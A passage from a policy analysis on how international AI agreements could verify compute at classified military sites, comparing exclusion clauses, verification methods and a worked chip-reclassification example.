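> Each Party shall declare every site with more than 1,000 AI chips, including classified sites. It may limit inspectors' access to protect secrets, but shall then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the site complies.

This borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has no general exclusion for military sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote, and the two countries concerned take no part in it. The inspected state may use managed access, with measures much like those the United States later agreed with the IAEA, and may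 limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. If it gives less than full access, it must try to resolve the suspicion another way.

The convention's ordinary inspections have achieved a lot. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities, most of them verifiably destroyed. But no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so nobody knows whether managed access would settle a serious accusation about a secret military site.

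Congress also weakened the rule for the United States. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but the 1998 law implementing it lets the President deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. This amounts to a national security exclusion in domestic law. A President who used it would probably violate the convention, but no challenge inspection has tested this.

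An AI agreement could face the same problem, since any legislature could pass a similar law. In response, the parties could write the agreement so that it presumes an uncooperative state has broken the rules, or defines the refusal itself as a violation, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes. Penalties would still depend on politics. Syria's penalty for using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections seems mild. It lost certain rights and privileges under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

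This clause would reveal to a rival roughly what the classified machines can do and where they are, which would let an enemy target them. It would also bring inspectors near secret work. These are real risks, but states have accepted similar ones. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The most likely abuse is that the state hides so much that inspectors can't verify anything. The clause should therefore list a few facts that the state may never hide, including the number and type of chips and the site's electricity use.

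### No exclusion

The last clause is the simplest to write:

> This Agreement applies to all AI compute under a Party's jurisdiction or control, including compute used for military purposes. Inspectors shall have the access they need to verify its use.

A rival could learn almost everything, perhaps including what the machines were calculating. At a weapons laboratory, inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons might also pick up information that would help someone build a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist with that in any way. The clause could therefore conflict with the treaty unless the parties restricted who inspected the laboratories and what they saw.

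This is the clause the inspecting side could most easily abuse, by inventing suspicions to get its experts into a competitor's best laboratories. Scher and colleagues limit this by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, giving both sides a say in who inspects, and requiring inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. These limits are sensible, but inspectors would still remember what they saw.

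### Checking a computer without reading its work

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with plutonium from warheads, whose shape and exact composition are secret. In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how to verify such material after the two countries had declared it surplus. Their scientists built instruments that measured radiation from a closed container, with an "information barrier" that hid the readings from the inspector. The inspector saw only lights showing yes or no for set questions, such as whether the container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

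The partners showed working prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but the initiative ended in 2002 before either country had placed any material under it. The work showed that a machine could check a narrow fact about a secret object, but left open whether governments would rely on the result. The owner of the plutonium feared that the instrument might leak secrets, and the inspector feared that the owner might have rigged it.

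A similar instrument for computers might show a green light if no job in the past month exceeded an agreed size. Baker and colleagues describe the likely parts in a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors would record measurements such as power use. Equipment that both sides had vetted would analyse the results confidentially and compare them with the operator's declaration. Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably remain possible to circumvent such devices until researchers make substantial progress.

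| Method | What it could show at a classified site | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts from sales records, registers and gate checks | How many chips the site has received | Smuggled chips; nothing about use | Usable now, if states open their records |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and power lines, down to about 10,000 H100s | Underground sites; nothing about use | Usable now |
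| Power measurement | A rough upper limit on computing | Training and simulation both use power | Meters exist; turning readings into FLOP needs research |
| Network taps and other sensors with a limited answer | Whether a job exceeded an agreed size | Either side may suspect tampering | Not ready |
| Security features inside the chips | A record of what each chip ran | The owner or maker may defeat them | Not ready against a determined state |

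The first two methods carry over well from arms control, partly because nobody has to enter the machine room. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies can find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The machine in a large weapons laboratory is therefore hard to hide, but a small machine built to escape a cap might not be.

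Power measurement is less reliable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a site's FLOP from its energy use, but warns that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A state could also hide a data centre at a power plant, or pump its waste heat into a large body of water. The estimate also depends on knowing the chip type, which is another reason to forbid the state from hiding that information.

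Weapons laboratories also routinely run large simulations that have nothing to do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that checks based on a data centre's total power use would be ineffective if the centre also ran other power-hungry work. The paper proposes giving AI its own data centres, but laboratories increasingly combine simulation with AI on one machine.

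Numerical precision might help distinguish AI training from physics simulations. Traditional simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, while AI training usually uses 16 bits or fewer. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict numerical precision to tell AI work from other work. An instrument that counted only low-precision operations would reveal little about a warhead calculation. A laboratory could evade it by training a model in 64-bit arithmetic, but training would be much slower. A bigger difficulty is that a laboratory may have good reasons to train small models for its physics work, so the instrument would need a size limit rather than a ban on low-precision arithmetic.

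The same draft suggests limiting the bandwidth between chips, because with 2025 methods, training a model needs far more bandwidth than running one. This limit would suit a commercial data centre that only runs finished models for customers, but it would probably make a supercomputer unfit for large simulations, which also need fast links between chips.

Readiness could change quickly, but in 2025 the most secure methods were still years away. Scher and colleagues relied on an estimate that strong security features inside chips would take two to five more years, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest. They knew of no significant progress since the estimate first appeared. Baker and colleagues thought that whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. At a weapons laboratory, though, staff are chosen partly for their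 ability to keep secrets and face severe laws against disclosure. An agreement that began in 2026 would have to rely mainly on counts, images and rough power estimates.

### When 300,000 chips become secret

Suppose a state that follows the rules it has accepted has 1,000,000 AI chips in declared data centres and 50,000 in excluded ones, each equivalent to one H100. It then reclassifies 300,000 of the declared chips as national security machines without moving them. It now has 700,000 declared chips and 350,000 excluded ones, which raises the excluded share from about 5% to a third.

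| Rule | What a rival sees before | What a rival sees after | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | 1,000,000 chips | 700,000 chips | The original 50,000, and where the 300,000 went |
| List the state chooses | 1,000,000 chips | 700,000 chips | The same, and whether security was the reason |
| Total without details | 1,000,000 open and 50,000 withheld | 700,000 open and 350,000 withheld, with 60 days' notice | Location and use of the withheld chips |
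| Each site with managed access | 1,050,000 chips by site, 50,000 with limited access | The same chips by site, 350,000 with limited access | What the 350,000 chips are running |
| No exclusion | 1,050,000 chips under full inspection | No change | Very little, if inspection works |

Under the first two rules, a rival would notice the fall to 700,000. But the state might have scrapped or exported the missing chips, and it would not have to declare what happened to them. If the declaration gave only a national total, the state could also hide the fall by adding 300,000 new chips to its civil data centres in the same year. A register with sites and serial numbers would prevent that.

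Satellites would not reveal the change, because the buildings, cooling and power lines would stay the same. Only the legal status would change, so a rival would depend on the declaration to learn of it, and the timing of declarations would matter. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, 350,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. If declarations were yearly, the state could complete about 110 such runs before the rival learned of the change, whereas with 60 days' notice the rival would know before the first run began.

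The original 50,000 chips alone could complete the same run in about 23 days, so a state could break a ban on runs of that size without reclassifying anything. The extra 300,000 matter more if the agreement limits a country's total compute, or if the state wants to train several models at once.

### Why agencies want an exclusion and rivals may refuse one

The security agencies' best argument against a register of classified machines is that an enemy could use it to choose which buildings to bomb or hack. The draft by Scher and colleagues strengthens this argument because it lets states use sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against chips that threaten to produce superintelligence. It also lists remote shutdown devices among the possible monitoring tools. A laboratory that maintains a country's warheads would be unlikely to accept an off switch that it did not fully control, or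 a foreign sensor attached to its main computer.

The agencies can also argue that many small disclosures could together reveal secret work, including work that doesn't involve AI. A jump in classified computing might coincide with a new warhead design, and changes in power use might show when the laboratory was busiest. An agency that had spent decades hiding its work from nuclear inspectors would reasonably ask why an AI agreement should expose it.

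Rivals would reply that they cannot limit their own AI while the other side keeps computers that nobody checks. If the excluded machines can complete a banned training run, each state has to trust the other not to do one. The United States would face the most suspicion because it has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, while China has about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. Even a small American exclusion could be large by another country's standards.

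The agencies have a strong case for hiding programs, data and the details of what a machine is doing, but a much weaker one for hiding the number of chips, at least in the United States, where Livermore has published El Capitan's chip count and power demand. Rivals need the chip count and some evidence about large training runs, but they have little need to know how a warhead simulation works. A bargain therefore seems possible on a declared total, a cap and limited access to the largest sites. Rivals would still have to accept some uncertainty about how the chips are used, because the instruments that could reduce it are not ready.
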